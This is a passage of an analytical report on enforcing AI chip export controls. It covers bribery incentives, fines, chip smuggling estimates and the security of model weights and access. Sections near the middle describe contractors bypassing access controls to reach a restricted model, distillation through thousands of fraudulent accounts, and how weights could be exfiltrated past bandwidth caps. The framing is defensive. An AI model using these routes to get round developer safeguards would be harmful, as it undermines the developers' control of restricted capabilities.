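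Suppose two partners each earn $2 million from smuggling and regard a conviction as a $10 million loss. If both stay silent, the authorities have a 10% chance of catching them, so silence is worth $1 million to each on average. If one confesses, the other is certain to be convicted and ends up $8 million worse off. The one who confesses gives up the $2 million and goes free, for a total of zero. Let q be the probability that the other partner confesses. Silence pays only if:

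(1 − q) × $1 million > q × $8 million

Staying silent is the better choice only if q, the chance that another conspirator confesses, is below one in nine, or about 11%. The partners therefore have to trust each other a great deal, and larger groups need even more trust. If five conspirators each have a 3% chance of confessing, any one of them faces an 11.5% chance that at least one of the other four will, so each does better by confessing first.

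The offer has to be generous to have this effect. A conspirator who confesses in return for half the usual punishment still loses $5 million, and would stay silent unless q exceeded two-thirds.

American prosecutors often make such deals after an arrest, as when Willy Sun agreed to testify in the Super Micro case. They make companies a clearer offer in advance. Under Justice Department policy, a company that promptly discloses its own export violation, cooperates and fixes the problem can generally expect to avoid prosecution. Paul Weiss' *Race to report* describes how the department and the Treasury are combining incentives for companies with awards for individuals, so a company that delays may be reported first by one of its employees.

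Prosecutors who offer leniency should reserve immunity for people who didn't lead the scheme, because otherwise the organiser may confess first and leave junior staff to go to prison. They should also look for messages or payments that support an informant's story, since someone seeking a deal may exaggerate what the others did. A conspirator who lives beyond the reach of American courts has little reason to accept a deal.

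### Punishing only the taker of a bribe

Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, suggested another way to give the two sides of a bribe opposing interests. *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe Should Be Treated as Legal* (2011) deals with "harassment bribes", which people pay to get something they are already entitled to. Basu proposed making it legal to pay such a bribe, doubling the punishment for taking one, and returning the money to the payer.

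Suppose an exporter deserves a licence, but an official demands $10,000 to release it. If the law punishes both of them, an exporter who pays has to keep quiet. Under Basu's proposal, the exporter could pay, collect the licence, report the official and recover the $10,000. An official who expects this will probably not demand the bribe.

In a laboratory experiment, *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), Klaus Abbink and colleagues found that immunity for the payer could greatly reduce bribery, but worked less well when payers gained little from reporting or officials could retaliate. Retaliation is a serious risk for chip exporters, who need licences from the same small agency year after year. Laboratory subjects play for small sums, so the experiment can't show how an official would respond to a bribe worth several years' salary.

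The proposal suits an exporter who pays to have a stalled application opened, but not a smuggler who buys an illegal approval, because the smuggler gains from the deal and won't report it. Immunity would only remove a risk that might have deterred him from offering the bribe. It could even let him threaten to report the first bribe unless the official approves the next shipment.

Basu limited his proposal to harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, and a law on chip licences should have the same limit. India's 2018 bribery law is a possible model. It protects people who were compelled to pay a bribe if they report it within seven days. When both sides gain from a bribe, both should face punishment, with leniency for whichever confesses first. Licensing decisions involve judgement, so it may be unclear whether an exporter was entitled to its licence.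 To check, a second official could decide the application again before prosecutors grant immunity.

### What the law allows and what companies have paid

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, someone who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $374,000 per violation (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

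| Company and year | What it sold | Approximate value | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.3 |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45 million | $140 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment to SMIC | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |

Cadence's total includes criminal penalties because the company pleaded guilty. Seagate agreed to pay in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million. At a 10% discount rate, these were worth only about $236 million when they began.

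*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of chip technology to China. Applied Materials and Cadence account for more than four-fifths of that. Prosecutions for smuggling finished AI chips have so far mostly produced charges against, and guilty pleas from, individuals and small firms.

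*The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, an August 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, calls for sharply higher penalties. It mentions the $95 million Cadence paid to BIS and the almost $2 billion TD Bank paid for weak controls on money laundering. The totals alone are a poor guide to severity, because Cadence's full penalty was about three times the value of what it had sold. A company deciding whether to break the rules would weigh the penalty, and the chance of having to pay it, against its profit.

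### When a fine becomes a cost of business

A fine deters a company that weighs only money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is larger than the profit. BIS said that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its estimated profit from the sales, so a penalty of that size would deter such a company only if the chance of paying were nearly 50% or higher. The legal maximum of about $2.2 billion would have lowered that threshold to 7%. BIS hardly needed to detect Seagate's sales to Huawei, because Seagate made them openly, maintaining that the rule did not cover its drives, but a company selling secretly would expect a much lower chance of being fined.

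How likely a fine must be to deter a smuggler depends on the price gap. Suppose the goods cost V where they are legal, and the gap is a share g of that price. The smuggler's profit before other costs is gV and the maximum civil fine is 2V, so the fine deters only if the chance of paying it is at least g/2.

| Date | Gap as share of US price | Required chance of paying the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
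| July 2025 | 50% | 25% |
| Late 2025 | 18% | 9% |
| April 2026 | 82% | 41% |
| November 2026 | 445% | Above 100% |
| Early December 2026, lowest estimate | 150% | 75% |

At November's price gap, someone who diverted $100 million of servers and paid the $200 million fine every time would still make $245 million before other costs. Those costs may be large, and November's figures are asking prices, so the real profit is probably lower. BIS could also base the fine on the resale price in China, which would raise the maximum to $1.09 billion and lower the required chance of being fined to 41%.

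Raising the maximum fine does not deter a front company with $2 million in the bank, because its owners can lose the $2 million and start another company. The threat of prison, or of seizure of the servers before they are sold, would deter the owners much more.

### Cutting off future supply

An established reseller also has future business to lose. Suppose it earns $10 million a year from selling AI chips honestly and could make $5 million by diverting one order. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty needed to deter it is $50 million, which it would lose if it were cut off from chips for five years. BIS can cut it off with a denial order, which bars a company from trading in goods covered by US export rules. A chip designer can also refuse to sell to it.

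This threat does not deter a company set up for a single order. Suppliers can solve this by accepting large orders only from resellers with several years of honest trade, so that every large buyer has something to lose.

Threatening to cut off a whole company's chip supply over one employee's smuggling can also give everyone there a reason to hide it. So a supplier should promise to keep selling to a company that reports the smuggling early, dismisses those responsible and helps to trace the chips.

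Some companies are too important to bar from exporting altogether, and BIS suspended its denial orders against both Seagate and Applied Materials. It could instead bar such a company from selling to the customer involved for several years, or bar the executives who approved the sales from working on exports. Barring the executives would keep the factories running, and the company couldn't take on the penalty for them as it could by paying a fine.

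## Controlling rented computing and model access

Cutting off a reseller's chip supply stops it from diverting more chips, but someone who has stolen a copy of a model's weights needs no further supply. An inventory check won't reveal the theft because the original file is still there.

Only a few developers make the strongest models, and only a few foundries make the best chips, but a leak does more to undermine control of a model. A forbidden buyer that obtains 3 million dies still needs a foundry to make the next million. With model weights, one leaked copy is enough to end the developer's exclusive control of that model, because whoever has it can make more copies at almost no cost. The developer regains its advantage only with its next model.

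A barred user may also rent chips abroad or query a model through an account. The relevant insiders then include staff who approve accounts, contractors who test models, and resellers who buy access in bulk.

### The engineer who copied Google's plans

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft by an AI company's employee. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They did not include model weights, so a competitor could have used them to build a better data centre but would still have had to train its own model.

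During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company and had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be in the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Google evidently didn't stop the uploads, which continued for almost a year, and Ding kept his job until he resigned in December 2023. The uploads went to his personal account on Google's own cloud service, so the destination may not have looked suspicious.

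In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing. Ding's lawyer had argued at trial that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

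On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. The legal maximum was ten years on each count.

An engineer deciding whether to steal will care more about the likely sentence than the maximum. Suppose the engineer regards a year in prison and the end of a career as a $3 million loss. Under the honesty condition, that loss deters the engineer from taking a bribe of up to $3 million if the chance of detection is 0.5, but only up to $333,000 if it is 0.1. A rival or a foreign government could pay far more for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

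The United States can also penalise those who stood to gain. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it, alleging that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Such sanctions could deter investors who have American assets or need American banks, but they do little to a military laboratory that has neither.

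### The contractors who reached Mythos

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model was skilled at attacking software. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first.

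Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement, though not for cybersecurity (Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier, and said it had found no compromise of its own systems (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

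Anthropic's August Risk Report gave a fuller account of what was probably the same incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises it. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a credential and used models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for roughly two of them, which fits the interval between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's story. Anthropic maintains that nobody took model weights, saw customer data or breached its core networks.

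Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the contractors had had access for about two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. A faster response would have shortened that access by almost nothing, but an alarm triggered when contractors used a model not assigned to them might have caught them on the first day.

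The Risk Report also disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated or tested models for Anthropic had access to them without the filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons. These people generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of those suppliers.

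With that many people, even very rare dishonesty matters. If one person in 10,000 would misuse the access, a group of 50,000 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 0.5% for a group of 50.

Anthropic later had one of its models search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, although staff would probably never have read a conversation that the model failed to flag.

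### Resold accounts and copied answers

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still train another, usually weaker, model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. It also alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

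MiniMax allegedly accounted for 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so intermediaries that could open accounts resold it there. OpenAI made a similar but more general complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China that month.

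Each account could have looked ordinary, because sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 each, or seven or eight a day over three months. Many office workers send more than that. A limit on each account would therefore have caught very little, so the developer has to detect that thousands of accounts are connected. Anthropic says it did this with internet addresses, request data and other technical indicators (AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*).

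Copying answers is also cheap. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text) and tokens cost $15 per million, 16 million answers would cost $480,000, less than the American price of one B300 server.

The figures are evidence that someone broke Anthropic's terms on a large scale, but they don't measure how much the copying helped. The answers don't contain the weights of Anthropic's model, and a model trained on them learns mainly the skills that the questions drew out. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would amount to 300 million tokens on the same assumption, while developers train large models on trillions. A few hundred million well-chosen tokens could still teach a model a particular skill. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

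Anthropic has responded by strengthening account verification, using software that looks for signs of distillation, and sharing technical indicators with other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*. Better identity checks would raise the cost of an operation like this one. If a convincing false identity costs $50, 24,000 of them would cost $1.2 million, more than twice the price of the answers. A buyer who used fewer accounts more heavily would pay less but be easier to spot.

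Resellers of model access have as little reason as chip resellers to question a customer, so the same know-your-customer checks apply. One warning sign might be a new customer in Singapore that sends questions in Chinese around the clock, though this may be innocent, since many people in Singapore speak Chinese.

### Keeping the weights inside

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. It defines five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

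| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations, when the target is a top priority |

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced measures against theft of its model weights by non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and two-person authorisation. The policy behind them called for protection against "basic insider risk", but not against sophisticated insiders or those working under state pressure. Under the definitions at the time, an insider with access to the systems that process the weights counted as sophisticated, so the policy did not call for protection against the employees best placed to steal them.

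*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that Anthropic probably did not meet even this standard, because model weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them, and those companies have insiders too. Anthropic has maintained that it meets the standard. Outsiders cannot settle this without an inspection, and publishing details of the defences would help thieves.

Anthropic's 2026 policy is stricter. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the policy requires protection against insiders and that it recommends the whole industry guard against them up to and including the chief executive, naming RAND's SL4. The recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4. Including the chief executive is sensible, because an executive who can dismiss two engineers may also be able to make both of them approve a copy.

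Limits on outgoing data are the most distinctive of these defences, since they exploit the size of the file. If the file has S bytes and the connection carries r bits a second, copying it takes:

time = 8S / r

A large model could plausibly be one terabyte (a trillion bytes). The table shows how long it would take to copy out a model of that size, and the chance that someone notices before the copying finishes, assuming a 5% chance of noticing each day.

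| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.5% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 38% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 99% |

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file. Storing each number in a quarter of the space cuts 93 days to 23, which lowers the chance of detection to about 70%, but it also makes the model somewhat less accurate.

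A busy developer can't cap its total outgoing traffic at 1 megabit a second, because it has to send answers to customers. Suppose each server produces 5,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. That is only 0.16 megabits a second, so a 1-megabit cap on each server leaves plenty of room. But 1,000 such servers together send 160 megabits a second, and a thief who could replace all of that traffic could take about 1 terabyte in only 14 hours. The developer therefore has to cap each server separately and also check that outgoing data matches customers' requests.

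A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from copying the weights onto a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold a terabyte. The machines that store the weights should accept no removable drives, and guards should control who can reach them. A cap also doesn't protect documents. If Ding's 2,000 pages took up 100 megabytes, they would have taken about 13 minutes to send at 1 megabit a second.

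The cap creates a reason to bribe whoever can raise it. Requiring two people to approve each change helps, but an engineer who approves forty routine changes a day for a colleague will probably approve an improper one too. Requests to move the weights or lift the cap should be rare enough to stand out, and should go to someone who reports to a different manager than the requester.

A separate team should keep the logs, and the people it monitors should not be able to turn them off. At Anthropic, the setting that disabled the biological filters for contractors also disabled the record of what those filters would have caught, so nobody could find the affected conversations without searching the raw transcripts. Logs are more useful when the team compares them with each other. In Ding's case, the badge record allegedly showed him in a California office while he was in China, and a log of where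 he was connecting from could have contradicted it.

Restricting access to the weights to a few people is probably the cheapest defence, but researchers dislike it because they study the weights to improve the model. Most of them could work through a system that runs their experiments and returns the results without releasing the weights. This slows some research, which a company in a close race will resent. A theft by a hostile state would also harm the public more than the company, so a developer left to itself will probably spend too little on security.

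### Renting the chips

When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, as Alibaba reportedly did when this was generally lawful, customs records and location checks show nothing unusual, because the chips never move. But the operator knows which account is using which machines and can end the service within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled server from Shenzhen. Some people therefore prefer renting chips to China over selling them. However, a customer who has finished training a model can download the weights and keep using them even if the operator later cuts off the account to prevent further training.

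The November 2026 rule requires a licence for rented computing starting at about 750 H100s per data centre, but companies can do a lot below that threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. An H100 is at least as fast, so 750 of them could do the same work in about five months without exceeding the threshold. A company could get ten times as much computing by renting 750 chips from each of ten operators. Linking distant data centres for one training run is difficult, but the company could easily use them for separate experiments or to serve its customers.

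As with orders for servers, only BIS could add these rentals up, and it would need operators to report their largest customers and who owns them. Operators have a reason not to report suspicious customers, because 750 chips rented at an assumed $2 an hour each bring in about $13 million a year. A manager who notices that a new customer shares a bank account with a Chinese company would have to give up that revenue to report it.

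The rule also gives BIS less influence over a data centre that needs no more chips, because the duty falls on the seller of new chips. The Remote Access Security Act would help by giving BIS clear authority over remote access itself. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it isn't among the three chip measures cleared for December's defence package.

Even with that authority, BIS would need to know who the renter is. A Singapore front company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them, and it can rent by the month, without a building or power contract that anyone could inspect. The operator can check who pays, who owns the customer and where the users connect from. Examining the customer's work would reveal more, but honest customers won't rent from an operator that reads their data.

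### Restricted releases and what open weights do to them

Developers increasingly sell a limited version of a model to the public and reserve the full one for selected users. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers. Anthropic similarly sells Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, points out that the two have identical weights and differ only in that Fable 5 has broader filters.

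This makes a restricted release easier to breach from inside than it sounds. An insider can give a friend access to the full model by changing the settings on one account, without smuggling out a terabyte of weights. The contractors' missing filters show how long a wrong setting can last. The developer should therefore treat a settings change like a request to copy the weights, requiring a second approver and a log that neither person controls.

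There is some evidence that restricting access to models works while the restrictions last. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models in cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. All the cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But the company can report only what it detects, and it needed a tip to find the contractors using Mythos Preview.

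The value of any such restriction depends on what people can get elsewhere. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download and run. Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can cut off their access or restore filters they have removed. The blog commentary offers the opinion that GLM 5.3, one of these models, is as capable as Mythos 5, which looks generous. GLM 5.3 scored 45 on a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to a comparison that the Chinese company Xiaomi cited in September 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had scored 53 on the same index earlier that month. The index doesn't measure hacking in particular, so the gap in hacking ability could be narrower or wider.

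If open-weight models are a few months behind restricted ones, a restriction can delay a barred company by only those few months. Suppose the company could earn $5 million a month from a stolen model until a free one catches up. The stolen copy would be worth at most $30 million to it with a six-month lag, but at most $5 million with a one-month lag, so the company would offer an insider less. Open weights therefore make the restriction less valuable but also easier to enforce.

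A restriction that lasts only a few months can still help if defenders use the time. Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. If companies can repair most of these before an equally capable model is free to download, the restriction will have worked, even though it was temporary. This doesn't apply to biological weapons, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to them in a few months.

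Chip controls still have some effect after a model's weights leak or its developer publishes them, because users need chips to run the model. The controls limit a company that wants to serve millions of people much more than they limit a small laboratory. One smuggled B300 server has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to run a one-terabyte model for a small team.

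## Judging whether the restriction works

A government that restricts chips needs to know its leakage, meaning how many chips still reach forbidden users. Most people who know this number are breaking the law, so officials tend to report arrests and seizures instead. Those counts can rise whether enforcement is getting better or worse.

### Why seizures are a poor guide

On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million whose papers described them as electric components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Customs linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers. Seizures from this network have passed $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12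 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

A rise in seizures doesn't by itself show that enforcement has improved. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 servers one year and customs officers seize 100, then the officers seize 200 the next year. If smugglers sent 1,000 again, the officers caught twice the share, and 800 servers got through, down from 900. If smugglers sent 2,000, the officers caught the same share as before, and 1,800 got through. A fall in seizures is just as ambiguous, because smugglers may have given up or may have bribed someone at the airport.

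Changes in the law also affect the count. Malaysia did not require permits to export these chips or move them through the country until 2025, so some of the seizures since then reflect the new rule. Arrests also lag behind the smuggling. Prosecutors charged three men in the Super Micro case in March 2026 over servers sold in 2024 and 2025, so a year with many prosecutions may mostly reflect earlier smuggling.

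Better measures use evidence that the insiders under scrutiny don't produce, such as chip prices in China, the serial numbers of chips found there, and another country's customs records.

### How many chips have leaked

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. It reached this figure by multiplying the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each was likely to handle. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called these listings patchy and probably unreliable.

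*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, covers 2024 and 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. It compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

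| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or missing. It lowered that figure to account for false or overstated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it followed CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each sold, which gave 700,000.

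The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent. They share some cases, and ChinaTalk's figure builds on the CNAS one. Almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, and nobody has charged Megaspeed with anything.

The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. If 300,000 smuggled chips were detected, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%, before adjusting for false allegations.

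Counting sellers' listings can overstate how many servers are for sale, because several middlemen may advertise the same one. *倒卖B300*, a report in the Chinese magazine Caijing, follows a middleman who went to Shenzhen in August 2026 to find B300 servers. He heard that an owner was staying at a certain hotel and found 40 or 50 other middlemen waiting outside. After two months he had not completed one sale. Such overcounting may have been less of a problem in 2024, when chips were easier to get.

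None of these estimates covers 2026 or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. They are enough to establish that smuggling has been substantial, but their range is far too wide to show whether a new rule has cut it by a third.

### What the black-market price reveals

The price gap that funds bribes also measures how scarce restricted servers are in China. An official can hide a bad inspection report but can't easily fake the price gap, because that would require getting Chinese buyers to pay $3 million for a server they could get for $600,000.

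The timing of price changes can help test claims about their cause. Sellers in Shenzhen were quoting more than 15 million yuan in September and 17 million by 10 October, according to Caijing, compared with about 4 million in late 2025. The price in early December was 22 million. Nearly three-quarters of the rise therefore came before BIS published its rule in November, although press reports linked that month's $3 million prices to the rule.

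Comparing rental prices in China with those elsewhere helps to separate the effect of the restriction from that of demand. The American price for a B300 chip fell about 7% between October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, while one reseller said that Chinese prices had risen nearly 10% since mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker. A worldwide rise in demand should have raised both. The difference suggests that the restriction made chips scarcer in China, although one reseller's account is weak evidence.

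The price roughly tripled between April and December, but this doesn't show how many servers arrive. If demand had stayed the same, sales would have fallen by about 42% with an elasticity of −0.5, or about 81% with an elasticity of −1.5. Demand probably grew, so sales may have fallen less or even risen.

Asking prices can also mislead. One seller in Caijing's report would sell a server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for future delivery, so the price of the first one meant little. Rents are probably more reliable, because a customer can test a rented machine within minutes. The prices of substitutes are useful too. According to Thubron, the price of a workstation card that some AI start-ups use rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026. That rise would be odd if B300s were plentiful and the high quotes were all scams.

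### Customs records, share prices and serial numbers

When goods cross a border legally, the customs services on both sides record them. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei, in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to mainland China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was larger for products that China taxed more heavily, and each extra percentage point of tax added about 3% to evasion. Importers also passed off heavily taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes.

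For chips, the incentives are reversed. A smuggler has to deceive the country the servers leave, but selling them isn't illegal in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $281,000 per server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 11,400 servers containing 91,000 chips, a fifth of the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in those years. Malaysia's seizures from the airport syndicate amount to less than 1% of the difference.

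Part of this gap has innocent explanations. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin, so if a server is made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The categories are also broad. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose 366% in the year to March 2025, to almost $1.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, but either a data-centre boom or smuggling could explain that. Smugglers who also lie to Chinese customs, which has blocked some Nvidia chips, leave no gap.

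A closer copy of Fisman and Wei's test would check whether the gap is larger for restricted servers than for ordinary ones, and whether it widened after each tightening of the rules. Differences in record-keeping would affect both kinds of server and wouldn't change each time the rules did. But the test would work only if customs codes distinguished the two kinds.

In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010), Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara looked for a different sign of smuggling. They studied how arms makers' share prices moved when fighting suddenly grew or eased in countries under an arms embargo. Worse fighting shouldn't help a maker that obeys the embargo, and may hurt it by delaying the return of legal sales, but it should help one that is secretly selling there. They found that worse fighting had no significant effect on share prices across all companies, but a large positive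 effect for those based in countries where illegal sales were less likely to bring legal trouble or damage a company's reputation.

This method would be hard to apply to chips. Most resellers have no traded shares, and Nvidia is so large that news about its legal business would hide any gain from smuggling in its share price. The method might work for a listed server builder, but researchers would need events that raise demand for smuggled servers without changing legal sales, and chip news usually affects both. Even then, a suspicious rise in the share price would only be a reason to investigate the company, and wouldn't show how many servers were smuggled.

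Serial numbers are the most direct evidence. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The customer had signed an agreement not to resell the rack to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

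With more serial numbers, investigators could replace Epoch AI's assumed detection rate with a measured one. Suppose they obtain the serial numbers of 40 smuggled servers in China and find that ten came from shipments they had already identified as diverted. That would suggest they had been detecting about a quarter of the smuggling, so the true total is about four times what they knew of. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate works only if the 40 servers are fairly representative, and they may not be, because the servers that are easiest to find may belong to careless smugglers whom investigators already know.

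### One leak, three aims

Whether 660,000 leaked H100-equivalents amount to failure depends on what the restriction is for.

If the aim is to slow the growth of China's total computing power, smuggling has seriously weakened the ban but hasn't defeated it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so smuggling raised the total by half, from roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents to 2 million. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, smuggling saved China roughly five months, the time it takes to grow by half. The true saving is probably smaller, since some buyers would otherwise have bought Huawei's chips or rented computing power abroad.

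The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. Even if these figures omit all smuggled chips, adding them would leave China with less than a fifth of the American total.

If the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, the total number leaked hardly matters. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are enough to fill seven servers, but they make up less than 0.01% of the estimated total. Even if a crackdown stopped 99% of smuggling, more than a hundred times that number of chips would still get through.

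A better test for this aim is whether known military buyers get what they want, how long they wait and what they pay. The 56 chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The Lui indictment puts the price of an H100 at about $35,000, so these buyers may have paid no premium, though some of their chips could have been cheaper models. C4ADS notes that its search covered only six months of records and missed any chips that the documents didn't name. Other barred users are buying in China too. One seller in Shenzhen claims to have customers from Russia and Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

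A third possible aim is to prevent any large training run without permission. This requires converting chips into training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

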